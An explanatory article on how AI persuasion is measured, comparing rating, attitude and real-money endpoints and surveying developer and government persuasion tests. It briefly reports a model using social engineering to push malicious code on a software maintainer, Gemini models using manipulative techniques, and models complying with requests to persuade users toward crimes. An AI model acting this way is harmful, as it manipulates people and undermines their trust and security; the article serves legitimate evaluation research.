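# Measuring AI persuasion: what people do with real money versus how persuasive they say the AI was

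## What can be measured when an AI tries to persuade someone

In an experiment on AI persuasion, a person reads a message from an AI model or chats with one, and researchers record whether the model moved that person towards a view or action chosen in advance. The models are large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and people nearly always communicate with them in typed text. Psychologists, political scientists, AI companies and government bodies run these experiments. Some want to understand how persuasion works, and others want to decide whether a model is safe to release.

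The tests use quite different measures of success. A participant can call an argument convincing without acting on it, or give money despite finding the AI tiresome. Researchers borrow the term "endpoint" from clinical trials for the outcome they use to judge whether persuasion happened in a study.

One way to measure persuasion is to see whether people give away some of their own money when asked. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), an AI model and professional fundraisers asked participants to give any portion of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The idea is older than today's chatbots. *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?* (2026) reanalyses 1,017 conversations, published in 2019 as PersuasionForGood, in which one online worker tried to persuade another to give the same charity part of their earnings from the task.

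Researchers running the £1 study could choose among at least seven endpoints.

| Endpoint | What the researchers would record |
|---|---|
| Rating of the message | "How convincing was the appeal?", from 0 to 100 |
| Rating of the partner | How knowledgeable, honest or pleasant the participant found the AI |
| Attitude change | Agreement that the charity deserves support, before and after the chat |
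| Stated intention | "If you had a £1 bonus, how much of it would you give?" |
| Free action | Whether the participant clicks a link to the charity's website |
| Costly action | How many pence of the actual bonus the participant gives up |
| Behaviour outside the study | Whether the participant gives the charity their own money in the following months |

### From words to deeds

The first two endpoints are persuasiveness ratings or similar measures, in which the participant judges the persuader. Partner ratings usually consist of several questions. Hackenburg and colleagues used seven, including how strong the partner's arguments were, how much the participant learned and how human the partner seemed. These answers are easy to collect and help explain why a conversation worked, but they don't establish whether it did. *Understanding Persuasive Interactions between Generative Social Agents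 and Humans* (2026) sets out a theoretical model in which people's views of the message and the agent jointly determine how effective persuasion is, with effectiveness defined as a change in what people feel, know or do about the topic. In this model, ratings capture one of the causes of persuasion, so a study that collects only ratings has not measured the effect. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) likewise treats perceived persuasiveness and attitude change as separate outcomes.

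Attitude change is also self-reported, but participants answer questions about the charity rather than the AI, so they don't have to work out what influenced them. The researcher asks the same questions twice and subtracts the first score from the second. Studies score the answers differently. Hackenburg and colleagues averaged three 0–100 items and measured how far the average moved. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind project, instead counted the people who moved toward the model's position. Those who began on the other side of the scale's midpoint and crossed over had "flipped", and those who began neutral or on the model's side and moved further toward it had "strengthened". A participant who goes from 48 to 52 can therefore count as a flip, even though the average has moved by a small amount.

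A stated intention is a forecast of one's own behaviour, and it can look much like the behaviour itself. In the experiment in *The Bots of Persuasion* (2026), participants received a "virtually allocated" €10 after talking to a chatbot and decided how much of it to donate to a wildlife charity, which was fictional. If such an allocation exists only on the screen, the participant's answer is a stated intention. Economists use the term hypothetical bias for the gap between what people say they would pay or give and what they do when the money is real.

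Some actions don't fit neatly into the table's division between free and costly. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured several kinds. Participants could sign a real petition, which took no money but required a name, an email address and consent to receive the organisation's emails. They could do the tedious work of clicking the screen up to 100 times, with each click raising 3p for the cause. They could also give away part of their own bonus. In a second experiment, they could also direct 25p of the researchers' money to the organisation behind the petition, to a different charity evaluator or to neither, so their choice could move real money without costing them anything.

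Donations are a useful measure because they vary in size, but very different patterns of giving can produce the same average. If participants give 30p on average, 60% of them could have given 50p each, which would suggest that the AI gets small concessions from most people. The same average could also mean that 30% gave the whole pound and the rest gave nothing, which would suggest that the AI completely persuades a minority. Researchers therefore often report both the share of participants who gave anything and the average gift among those who gave.

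Most people who worry about persuasive AI are worried about its effect on behaviour outside studies. This is the hardest endpoint to record, because researchers have to find the participants again or obtain records from a charity or an electoral roll. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants months later with a fresh £1 and the same choice, which tests whether an effect lasts but still takes place inside a paid survey. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) asks more broadly whether persuasion in studies translates into persuasion in the world.

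### Two meanings of "incentivised"

An incentivised behavioural endpoint is a choice by the participant that has real consequences, usually for their own pay. Giving up part of the £1 bonus qualifies, and so does directing the researchers' 25p, because it affects how much a charity receives. Ratings and promises do not qualify.

The literature also uses "incentivised" to describe persuaders. When researchers compare an AI with human persuaders, they pay the humans more for persuading better, because bored humans might make the AI look good by comparison. This payment is meant to improve the humans' persuasion and doesn't affect whether a participant's answer costs them money.

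A persuader can have money at stake when the person being persuaded does not, and vice versa. In the attitude experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, champion debaters competed for a top prize of £1,000 and earned a further bonus for each conversation, based on how persuasive they were relative to the AI. The people they talked to gave their answers on a slider and were paid the same wherever they set it. In the experiment by Akbulut and colleagues, the persuader was an AI model with no money at stake, and participants chose whether to give up a bonus (£3 in the UK version of the policy task). They call the experiment "incentive-compatible", an economist's term for a set-up in which people do best for themselves by choosing what they really prefer. The organisation that was supposed to receive the money was fictional, as participants learned afterwards.

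In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid both sides. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when a quiz taker chose the answer the persuader had been told to promote. For each question, a random draw decided whether that answer was correct, so following the persuader's advice earned quiz takers money on some questions and cost them money on others. In the donation example, by contrast, giving in to the AI always leaves the participant poorer. Liu and colleagues remark that earlier comparisons of humans and AI had often paid neither side, and that one had paid only the persuaders. The word "incentivised" in a title or abstract does not show which of these arrangements a study used.

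### Treatment effects and control conditions

Some people would give to a children's charity without any prompting. To find out what the AI added, researchers assign participants at random either to the persuasive conversation or to a control condition, which is whatever the comparison group gets instead. The treatment effect is the average outcome in the persuaded group minus the average in the control group:

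treatment effect = average(persuaded) − average(control)

Because participants were assigned at random, the groups should differ only in the conversation they had, apart from random variation that shrinks as the study grows. If participants the AI tried to persuade give 30p on average and control participants give 20p, the treatment effect is 10p, or 10 percentage points of a £1 bonus.

The size of a treatment effect depends on the control, so two studies can report quite different effects for equally persuasive models. In both Hackenburg projects, the comparison group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic, so everyone spent time typing to a chatbot and only the persuasion differed. Akbulut and colleagues instead gave their comparison group static cards to flip over, with arguments slanted towards the side the AI was promoting. Comparing the AI with a neutral chat measures the effect of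 being persuaded, while comparing it with the cards measures what a conversation adds to reading one-sided arguments. Suppose people give 30p after talking to the persuasive AI, 20p after a neutral chat and 26p after reading the cards. The AI's effect is 10p compared with the neutral chat, but only 4p compared with the cards.

For yes-or-no outcomes, some researchers report an odds ratio, which is the odds of the outcome in one group divided by the odds in the other. If 60% of the participants the AI tried to persuade give something and 40% of the control group do, the odds are 1.5 and about 0.67, and the ratio is 2.25. A rise from 10% to 20% gives the same ratio, although the gain is 10 percentage points instead of 20. An odds ratio reported without the underlying percentages therefore doesn't show how many people changed what they did.

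### Level and ranking

An evaluation can measure the level of persuasion, meaning whether a model persuades people at all and by how much. It can also rank two models, or two sets of instructions to the same model, by how much they persuade. An endpoint can be adequate for one of these purposes and useless for the other.

The following numbers are invented. Two models each ask a separate group of participants to donate to the charity, and a control group chats about recycling before deciding what to do with the bonus.

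| Group (invented data) | Average rating of the appeal, 0–100 | Average donation | Treatment effect on donation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 75 | 30p | +10p |
| Model B | 68 | 36p | +16p |
| Control | no appeal to rate | 20p | |

Both measures suggest that the two models were persuasive. People found both appeals fairly convincing, and both models drew more money than the control group gave unprompted. But the measures rank the models differently, with model A ahead on ratings and model B ahead on money. Model A might write rich, well-informed messages that people admire, while model B is a bit pushy and gets people to name a figure before the chat ends.

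The table has an empty cell because people in the control group, who talked about recycling, have no appeal to rate. Persuasiveness ratings therefore have no natural zero, and "fairly convincing" can be judged only against the midpoint of the scale. Ratings cannot measure a treatment effect against a neutral control, but they can compare one persuader with another, so much of their value depends on whether they rank persuaders correctly.

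Ranking two models on money does not require a control group, because the control figure cancels: (30 − 20) − (36 − 20) = 30 − 36 = −6p. Anything that adds the same amount to both models' totals also cancels. This could be an unusually generous set of participants, or a demand effect, where people give because the researchers seem to hope they will, provided that the effect is equally strong under both models. These distortions can still bias an estimate of level.

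The number of participants a study needs grows with the inverse square of the difference it is meant to detect. If individual donations vary with a standard deviation of 35p, researchers need roughly 190 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting model A's 10p effect at the usual 5% significance level, and roughly 530 per group for the 6p gap between A and B. A study large enough to show that both models persuade can easily be too small to detect a difference between them, so failing to find one is weak evidence that they are equally persuasive.

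A study that compares many models and prompts can test whether the ones that change attitudes most also get the most people to act. In their first petition experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated how each of 15 combinations of model and conversation type affected support for the petition and signing it, then checked whether the two sets of effects were correlated. They reason that if the effects are not correlated, a study that measures only attitudes can show that AI persuades and still mislead about which AI, or which technique, gets people to act.

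### Why the choice matters for safety testing

Developers of the most capable models publish rules for when a model needs extra safeguards before release. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is based on Critical Capability Levels, thresholds at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. A model reaches the level for harmful manipulation if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and severe harm could reasonably result. Lower alert thresholds serve as an early warning and may draw on test results.

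The tests have to measure outcomes less serious than severe harm. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes tests that measured belief change with a numerical opinion score and behaviour change with willingness to donate to a cause or sign a petition. Google compared participants who talked to the model with others who saw flashcards, which measures how persuasive the model is against that baseline. It also compared the new model with its predecessor, which ranks the two. Any conclusion about the Critical Capability Level then depends on inferring from these measures how people would act when much more is at stake.

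Suppose a developer orders a closer review of any model whose appeals score above 70 for persuasiveness. Of the two invented models, A would go to review and B would be released, although B gets more money out of people. If the threshold were instead a treatment effect above 15p, B would go to review and A would not. The measurements are correct in both cases, but only the second threshold is set in money, which makes it closer to a harm such as fraud.

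Many of the feared harms from AI persuasion are things people do after an AI persuades them. The UK AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) frames its research around what AI can get people to do. It describes an incident in the Institute's own testing in which a model, trying to solve a cybersecurity challenge, used social engineering to try to persuade the maintainer of an open-source software project to accept malicious code. The harm there depends on whether the maintainer approves the change, and hardly at all on what the maintainer thinks of the message.

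Money is not the right endpoint for every purpose. Google's wording covers beliefs as well as behaviour, and people persuaded of something false about a vaccine or an election may be harmed before anyone acts on it. Votes are secret, so a researcher who fears that AI will swing an election may only be able to ask people how they intend to vote. Being willing to give up 36p is also very different from being willing to give up one's savings.

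## How AI developers and government institutes test persuasion today

AI developers rarely ask anyone to give up money when they test a model for persuasion, and in several of the tests a second AI model takes the place of the person being persuaded. This is partly because developers release models so often that they want tests they can run on every version, whereas a study with hundreds of people requires recruitment, payment and an ethics review. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's equivalent of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, relies on automated tests for routine testing and uses slower methods, such as trials with experts, to check them.

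### OpenAI: graded replies and simulated payments

OpenAI published the first version of that framework in December 2023, with persuasion as one of four risk categories. OpenAI graded each new model from low to critical in every category and committed to releasing only models that scored medium or below once safeguards were in place. A model would score critical for persuasion if it could get almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their own interest.

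OpenAI's best-known persuasion test measured how persuasive people rated its models' arguments. The test is named after ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. OpenAI described the method in December 2024 in the system card for its o1 model, the report it published on the model's tests. The company collected replies that people had written on the forum and had its models reply to the same posts. Human graders then scored all the replies for persuasiveness from 1 to 5, and OpenAI calculated how often a model's reply beat a person's. Replies from o1 and its immediate predecessors did so roughly 80 to 90% of the time. OpenAI said it would regard anything above 95% as clearly superhuman.

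In OpenAI's test, bystanders rated how persuasive the replies were. On the forum itself, a poster whose view has shifted awards the reply a "delta", so that judgment at least comes from the person the reply was aimed at. OpenAI's graders had no such view to change. The test also compares models with ordinary forum users, who are not professional persuaders, and several models had already scored close together near the top of the range, which made it hard to distinguish better persuaders from good ones.

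The money in MakeMePay is imaginary. One model plays a con artist and tries to get a payment from another model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, which has been told that it has $100 to donate or use in some other way. OpenAI reported both how often the con artist got a payment and what share of the available money it took. In the system card for GPT-4.5 (February 2025), different models scored highest on the two measures. GPT-4.5 got a payment most often, in 57% of conversations, while the model behind OpenAI's "deep research" tool took the largest share of the money, 21%. GPT-4.5 had developed a tactic of asking for just two or three dollars.

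Street fundraisers would recognise the tactic, but the test can't show whether it works as well on people. GPT-4o has no real money to lose, and how readily it gives away imaginary dollars depends on how OpenAI trained it. It might be easier to persuade than a person if it was trained to be agreeable, or harder if it was trained to recognise scams. The percentages are therefore a poor measure of how persuasive a model would be with people. They could still rank models correctly if whatever persuades GPT-4o also persuades people.

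Another OpenAI game, MakeMeSay, is the only test of harmful manipulation in xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026). An attacking model has to get a defending model to say a codeword without using the word itself. The attacker loses if it hasn't succeeded after 15 turns or if the defender guesses the word. Against a version of Grok 3 Mini that does no extended reasoning, Grok 4.20 won 8% of games, compared with 13% for the older Grok 4. xAI concluded that a model that does badly on such a simple test is unlikely to pose significant risks through advanced persuasion.

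That inference assumes the game is an easier version of persuading people, but it may be a different skill. xAI describes the danger as models that are superhuman at manipulating beliefs and could contribute to large disinformation campaigns. Steering a chat towards the word "umbrella" takes planning and some guile, but it doesn't change anyone's mind. A model could be poor at it and still write very effective political arguments. Scores from different companies also aren't directly comparable, because each company picks its own defender.

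### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

When OpenAI launched deep research in February 2025, it kept the underlying model out of its API, which outside developers use to build on its models, while it reconsidered how to assess persuasion. On 15 April it removed persuasion from the framework. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced the change, the company said it would instead address persuasion through the Model Spec (its document on how its models should behave), limits on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse such as covert influence operations.

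OpenAI's reason was that persuasion does "not fit the criteria for inclusion" in the framework. Under the new criteria, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" (impossible with the tools of about 2021) and either instantaneous or irremediable. "Severe" means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI also wrote that many of the challenges of persuasion call for society-wide solutions, such as standards for labelling where content comes from.

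OpenAI did not go through the criteria one at a time, but persuasion seems to fall short on several. A model that talked a million people out of $1,000 each would cause $1 billion of damage, less than a hundredth of the threshold. A swing in an election has no obvious dollar value, and opinions that drift over months are neither instantaneous nor clearly irreversible. OpenAI also requires tests that closely track the potential for severe harm, which grading Reddit replies doesn't do. The case that persuasion falls short is weaker on novelty. Although propaganda is ancient, OpenAI counts an outcome as new if nobody could previously have achieved it at the same scale or cost, and cheap one-to-one persuasion of millions of people may qualify.

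Critics objected at once. *Fortune* quoted Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, who called the downgrade a mistake at a time when language models were becoming more persuasive. Courtney Radsch, a technology policy researcher, told the magazine that the decision ignored context, since persuasion may be gravely dangerous for children or people living under authoritarian governments. The safety research organisation FAR.AI has since made a similar case in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, which cites evidence that models can match or beat human persuaders in many domains, notes their low cost, and raises concerns about terrorist recruitment and large-scale personalised political manipulation.

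Much of this dispute is about which harms a framework for catastrophes should include. Someone can agree with Etzioni that models are getting more persuasive and with OpenAI that the likely damage falls below its threshold. Under its framework, OpenAI commits to publishing results for the categories it tracks, which no longer include persuasion, so it can now release a new model without a persuasion result. OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini, the first under the new rules, covers biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, but contains no persuasion test.

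OpenAI's framework still covers persuasion in one place. It lists "long-range autonomy", the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction, as an area for further research, and defines it to include successful social engineering where an attack needs it. That covers persuasion when it helps a model complete something like a cyberattack. A model tried to use persuasion this way in the AI Security Institute's incident with the software maintainer.

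### Google DeepMind: from a donation task to a capability threshold

Google DeepMind, by contrast, added persuasion to its framework after several years of experiments on people. *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (Phuong et al., 2024) tested the first generation of Gemini models on persuasion and deception tasks with paid participants. In one task, a chatbot tried to build rapport with participants, who then rated it on measures such as whether they would want to talk to it again. In another, "Money Talks", the chatbot tried to get participants to donate bonus money to charity. Other tasks tested whether it could persuade people to click a suspicious link or believe a false answer to a factual question.

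As early as 2024, a frontier developer's test suite included both ratings of the chatbot and donations. Each measure came from a separate task, with a different conversation and a different goal for the chatbot, so the suite could not show whether the most likeable chatbot also raised the most money. Phuong and colleagues found no evidence of strong dangerous capabilities for any of the dangers they studied, but they reported early warning signs.

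In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) introduced a Critical Capability Level for harmful manipulation. A representative said the company had built new tests that included human participants, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). The level remains in version 3.1 of the company's Frontier Safety Framework, published on 17 April 2026 (*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*), where it is listed under misuse alongside weapons and cyberattacks. Google DeepMind (2026) calls the level exploratory.

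Google classes manipulation as misuse, where the danger is a person deliberately using a model to manipulate others, so its tests have to measure how well the model manipulates when told to. Google also distinguishes harm done by the process of manipulation, such as bypassing a person's reasoning, from harm done by the outcome, such as a financial loss. Its framework covers only outcomes, so a model that tried many manipulative techniques but influenced nobody would be no closer to the threshold.

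Google ran one automated test and one human study on Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025. In the automated test, a chatbot played a user trying to make a decision. Google counted how often Gemini used manipulative techniques in these conversations and in transcripts from the human study. Gemini 3 Pro used these techniques more often than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, both when Google told it to persuade and when Google only asked it to help the user decide.

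The human study had 610 participants in the UK, recruited through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Google reports that 421 of them talked to a model and 189 saw flashcards instead. The model had a list of manipulative techniques it could use and instructions to persuade the participant of a chosen position. Google expressed the differences in belief and behaviour between the two conditions as odds ratios.

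Both Gemini models had a significantly larger effect than the flashcards on most measures. Google found no significant difference between the two models. It judged that the results were not near its alert thresholds and that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the Critical Capability Level.

The lack of a significant difference between the models is weak evidence that they are equally persuasive. If 421 people had talked to each model and about half had agreed to sign, the study would have had an 80% chance of detecting a gap of around 10 percentage points. The new model could therefore get several more people in every hundred to act, and the study could still find "no significant uplift". For the same reason, the finding that Gemini 3 Pro used more manipulative techniques without persuading more people is at most suggestive, though it gives some reason not to use a count of techniques as a measure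 of their effect.

It is also unclear whether the behavioural measure recorded gifts or promises, because Google describes it only as willingness to donate. Google DeepMind has said that it bases its tests of its models, including Gemini 3 Pro, on the methods of the larger nine-study experiment by Akbulut and colleagues, which used a fictional recipient.

Outside testers also gave Gemini 3 Pro about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and damage to democracy. They counted harmful answers, which were rare overall, but did not measure whether those answers would have persuaded anyone.

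Google has since given the subject more space. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) has a chapter of about 15 pages on harmful manipulation, covering threat models, elicitation (getting the model to perform at its best) and independent external testing. The assessment of the capability level takes up about 11 of those pages, more than the corresponding assessment for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

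### Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute

Anthropic published its main study of persuasion in April 2024 as research, without tying it to a release decision. In *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models*, Durmus and colleagues measured persuasion as attitude change. They chose 28 topics on which people might not yet have firm opinions, such as rules for online content and for space exploration, and wrote two opposing claims for each. Participants rated their agreement with a claim from 1 to 7, read one argument for it of about 250 words, and then rated their agreement again.

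Durmus and colleagues compared arguments written by successive generations of Claude models with arguments written by people, who could earn a bonus if theirs were the most persuasive. Among 3,832 participants, newer models generally changed people's views more than older ones, and arguments by Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's best model, were about as persuasive as the human ones. As a control, other participants read arguments against indisputable facts, such as the freezing point of water. Their answers hardly changed, which is some evidence that people don't shift simply because they are asked the same question twice.

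Participants' answers had no consequences in the study, and reading one short text is very different from having a conversation. Anthropic did not use the measure to set a threshold. In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its counterpart to the OpenAI and Google frameworks, the company acknowledged the risks of highly persuasive models but said that the capability was not yet understood well enough to include in its commitments.

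The UK government's AI Security Institute has measured the widest range of outcomes of any organisation in this section. Its researchers have recorded attitudes after political conversations, signatures on real petitions and donations from participants' own bonuses. These studies examine how AI can affect people in general, and their results are not automatically used in decisions about a particular model. For example, when OpenAI gave the Institute early access to o3 and o4-mini, the agreed tests covered cybersecurity, chemistry and biology, autonomy and the models' safeguards, but not persuasion.

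### Willingness to persuade

FAR.AI measures whether a model will try to persuade at all. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* describes a test in which researchers instruct a model to persuade a simulated user over several turns. A second model plays the user, starting with a set belief, and a third checks the persuader's messages for attempts to persuade. The 600 topics range from whether cake is better than pie to whether the user should abduct people.

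Many leading models complied when asked to persuade someone to commit a crime. FAR.AI later repeated the test with newer models and reported that GPT and Claude had improved, while Gemini had worsened. A model improves on this test by making fewer attempts to persuade on extreme topics. The quality of its arguments doesn't affect the result, so a model that argues unconvincingly for kidnapping does as poorly as one that argues for it brilliantly.

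FAR.AI's test deliberately leaves out the effect on people, because it would be unethical to test whether a chatbot can talk participants into abduction. It measures whether a model goes along with a request to manipulate, whereas Google's human study tells the model to manipulate and measures how well it does so. An ordinary chatbot needs both willingness and skill to cause harm this way. A model that always refuses is fairly safe however eloquent it is, at least until someone finds a way around the refusals, and a low FAR.AI score doesn't indicate what would happen then.

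### What the EU asks for

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, completed in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter names four risks that developers of the most capable models must always assess, including harmful manipulation. The Code describes this as strategically distorting people's behaviour or beliefs by targeting large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions. It singles out multi-turn conversations and influence that people cannot reasonably detect.

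OpenAI and xAI both have to assess persuasion as a risk, because OpenAI signed the Code and xAI signed its safety chapter. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in its own framework three months before it signed, and xAI tests for it with a word game.

Signatories to the Code can largely choose how to test persuasion. Their evaluations must be rigorous and state-of-the-art, and the Code gives examples of suitable methods, including simulations, adversarial testing and studies with human participants. It doesn't prescribe an endpoint, so a developer could submit attitude scores, donations or conversations between two models. Developers should also consider external validity, meaning whether a result holds outside the test, and a test with no people in it would be hard to defend on those grounds. Outsiders may not be able to judge the tests, because the full reports go to the EU's AI Office and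 companies have to publish only summaries, and only where these help to assess or reduce the risk.

The table sets out the endpoints and whether the target's choice had actual consequences.

| Body and test | Who is persuaded | Endpoint | Real stakes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, ChangeMyView (before April 2025) | Nobody; human graders read the replies | Persuasiveness rating | No |
| OpenAI, MakeMePay (before April 2025) | Another model | Simulated payment | No |
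| xAI, MakeMeSay | Another model | Saying a codeword | No |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 suite | Paid participants | Ratings of the chatbot; donation; other actions | Yes, in the donation task |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3 Pro | Paid participants in the UK | Stated belief; willingness to donate or sign a petition | Uncertain; in the larger experiment, a bonus but a fictional recipient |
| Anthropic, 2024 study | Paid participants | Attitude change | No |
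| UK AI Security Institute | Paid participants | Attitude change; petition signatures; donations | Yes, for petitions and donations |
| FAR.AI | A simulated user | Whether the model tries to persuade | No |
| EU Code of Practice | Developer's choice | None prescribed | Not required |

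## Ratings of persuasiveness and how well they predict persuasion

In OpenAI's ChangeMyView test, human graders scored replies for persuasiveness. Public health campaigns have long chosen their advertisements in a similar way. They show draft messages to members of the public, ask how convincing each one is, and run the ones that score highest. Health researchers call these scores "perceived message effectiveness". Most of the evidence on whether the scores predict persuasion comes from research on smoking and vaping, and much less comes from research on AI.

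### How researchers collect ratings

A typical questionnaire lists pairs of opposites, and readers mark where a message falls between them. *Identifying a Level-up Pathway for AI-assisted Counterspeech through Elaboration* (2026), an experiment in which people used AI to help write replies to vaccine-sceptical posts, used eight pairs on seven-point scales. Four pairs measure the message's overall impact, such as whether it is convincing or compelling. The other four measure attributes that might make it effective, such as whether it is logical or true to life. The researchers averaged all eight into one score. The mean was 6 out of 7, which leaves little room for a better message to score higher.

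A question like "How convincing is this?" also doesn't specify whom the message has to convince. Dillard and Ye (2008), in *The perceived effectiveness of persuasive messages*, asked 155 students and 100 members of the public whom they had in mind when they rated messages. Most were thinking of more than one person or group, and their choices varied from message to message. The more people or groups they had in mind, the higher their ratings tended to be. So two readers who rate a message 60 and 80 may have the same opinion of it but be thinking of different audiences.

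Some newer questionnaires ask only about the rater's own reaction. *Incremental criterion validity of message perceptions and effects perceptions* (Baig, Noar and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes "message perceptions", such as whether a message is informative or powerful, from "effects perceptions", which concern the rater's own behaviour, such as "This message discourages me from wanting to smoke". Researchers already use similar items on AI-made material. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence With Youth Codesign to Create Vaping Awareness Advertisements*, participants rated whether each advertisement grabbed their attention and how strongly it discouraged them from vaping.

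Ratings are popular mainly because they require fewer readers than measuring attitude change does. Once an appeal has shifted a reader's attitude, that reader can't provide a fresh test of the next appeal, so comparing 30 appeals on attitude change takes 30 groups of readers, and usually a control group too. With ratings, 200 readers who each scored ten of the appeals would provide about 67 ratings of each appeal. Differences between readers also matter less, because a reader who scores generously does so for all ten. And the researcher doesn't need a control group to see which appeal was rated highest.

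### Comparing people and comparing messages

In *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, Dillard, Weber and Vail (2007) pooled 40 estimates of the correlation between perceived effectiveness and attitude. The average was .41, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. They adjusted this figure upward because random error in questionnaires makes correlations look weaker than they are. Ratings of perceived effectiveness therefore account for about 17% of the variation in attitudes (.41 squared). They concluded that ratings are useful for choosing messages, but left open whether the ratings are biased and whether they cause attitudes or result from them.

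The communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe objected that correlations of this kind can't show which message to choose, because they compare people rather than messages. They show that someone who rates a message highly tends to have an attitude closer to the one it promotes. A campaign team needs to know whether the message with the higher average rating also has the larger average effect. O'Keefe's 2019 essay on the subject lists many researchers who had confused comparisons between people with comparisons between messages, including O'Keefe in an article the year before. Some of the studies cited in support of ratings could not have compared messages, because every participant saw the same ones.

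The following numbers are invented. Four people read a polished appeal for a new cycle lane, and four others read a blunt one. Each person rates the appeal from 0 to 100, and a researcher records how much their support for the lane changes, also on a 0–100 scale.

| Reader (invented data) | Polished appeal: rating | Polished appeal: shift | Blunt appeal: rating | Blunt appeal: shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
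| Least impressed | 60 | +1 | 50 | +4 |
| Less impressed | 70 | +3 | 60 | +6 |
| More impressed | 80 | +5 | 70 | +8 |
| Most impressed | 90 | +7 | 80 | +10 |
| Average | 75 | +4 | 65 | +7 |

Within each group, readers who rate the appeal 10 points higher shift 2 points more, so the correlation is perfect. Across all eight readers, the correlation is .53, which is higher than the average that Dillard, Weber and Vail found. Yet the polished appeal has the higher average rating and the smaller average effect. An evaluator who went by ratings would choose the polished appeal and get an average effect more than 40% smaller than the blunt appeal's.

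This can happen because a correlation within a group doesn't depend on the group's averages. It measures whether people who are above their group's average on one scale are also above its average on the other. If every reader of the blunt appeal had shifted another 20 points, the correlation within that group would be the same.

The example shows that ratings can pick the wrong message, but not how often they do. O'Keefe (2018) collected 151 pairs of messages for which researchers had measured both ratings and actual effects. The message with the higher rating was more effective in 58% of pairs, which was not significantly better than chance. Across 35 studies, the correlation between messages' ranks on ratings and their ranks on effects averaged −.05, or practically zero.

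This is a serious problem because ratings can't be compared with a neutral control, so they are mainly useful for ranking messages. Some of the wrong picks were probably unavoidable, though. When two messages work about equally well, chance can decide which one does better in an experiment, and no rating could reliably predict the result. Ratings might do better with messages whose effects differ a lot, but AI developers often want to compare a new model with a predecessor that is nearly as good.

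O'Keefe suggests that ratings depend more on the reader than on the message. For example, a smoker who has already set a date to quit may find an anti-smoking advertisement convincing and then quit as planned, while a committed smoker may find it silly and keep smoking. Ratings would then predict who quits even if the advertisement had no effect on anyone. In several studies O'Keefe cites, nonsmokers rated anti-smoking messages more highly than smokers did. In another, people who had already had the HPV vaccine rated messages promoting it more highly than people who had not.

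The trial in *Effects of Vaping Prevention Messages on Electronic Vapor Product Beliefs* fits this explanation. Researchers randomly assigned 569 young adults in Vermont to see eight messages about vaping or eight about sun safety. The vaping group responded favourably to their messages. A month later, those who had rated the messages more highly were less likely to intend to try cigarettes in the next year, although this analysis was exploratory. But across the whole sample, the researchers found no effect of the vaping messages on beliefs about vaping, perceptions of harm or behaviour. A researcher who looked only at the correlation within the vaping group might have concluded that the messages worked.

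### The case for ratings

Many health researchers still defend ratings, and some think the problem is the questions. They expect people to predict their own behaviour better when the question mentions that behaviour. Baig and colleagues tested this with 703 smokers in the San Francisco area. For three weeks, the smokers' cigarette packs carried messages about either the toxic chemicals in smoke or the proper disposal of litter. At the end, the smokers answered rating questions that mentioned their behaviour and ones that didn't, and reported what they had done in the past week.

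The researchers put both sets of ratings into one statistical model to see what each predicted after accounting for the other. Smokers with higher effects perceptions had more often stopped themselves from having a cigarette and were more likely to have tried to quit. Those with higher message perceptions paid more attention to the labels but, unexpectedly, were less likely to have tried to quit. Baig and colleagues warn that this last result may be a statistical anomaly, because the two kinds of rating were so closely correlated (.82) that they are hard to separate.

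Their study is a good reason to ask "does this make me want to quit?" rather than "is this convincing?". It doesn't answer O'Keefe's objection, because it again compares people. The smokers also rated the messages and reported their behaviour in the same survey, so those who had just tried to quit may have rated the messages more highly as a result. Baig and colleagues recommend using effects perceptions to rule out messages with bad scores, but caution that a good score doesn't guarantee that a message will change behaviour. Their data support that caution better than they support ruling messages out, since the researchers didn't test whether messages with low scores failed.

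Across six studies that followed people over time, individuals' ratings of anti-tobacco messages had an average correlation of .26 with later intentions to quit and .20 with quitting behaviour. These correlations are modest, and how ready people already were to quit could explain them as well as persuasion could.

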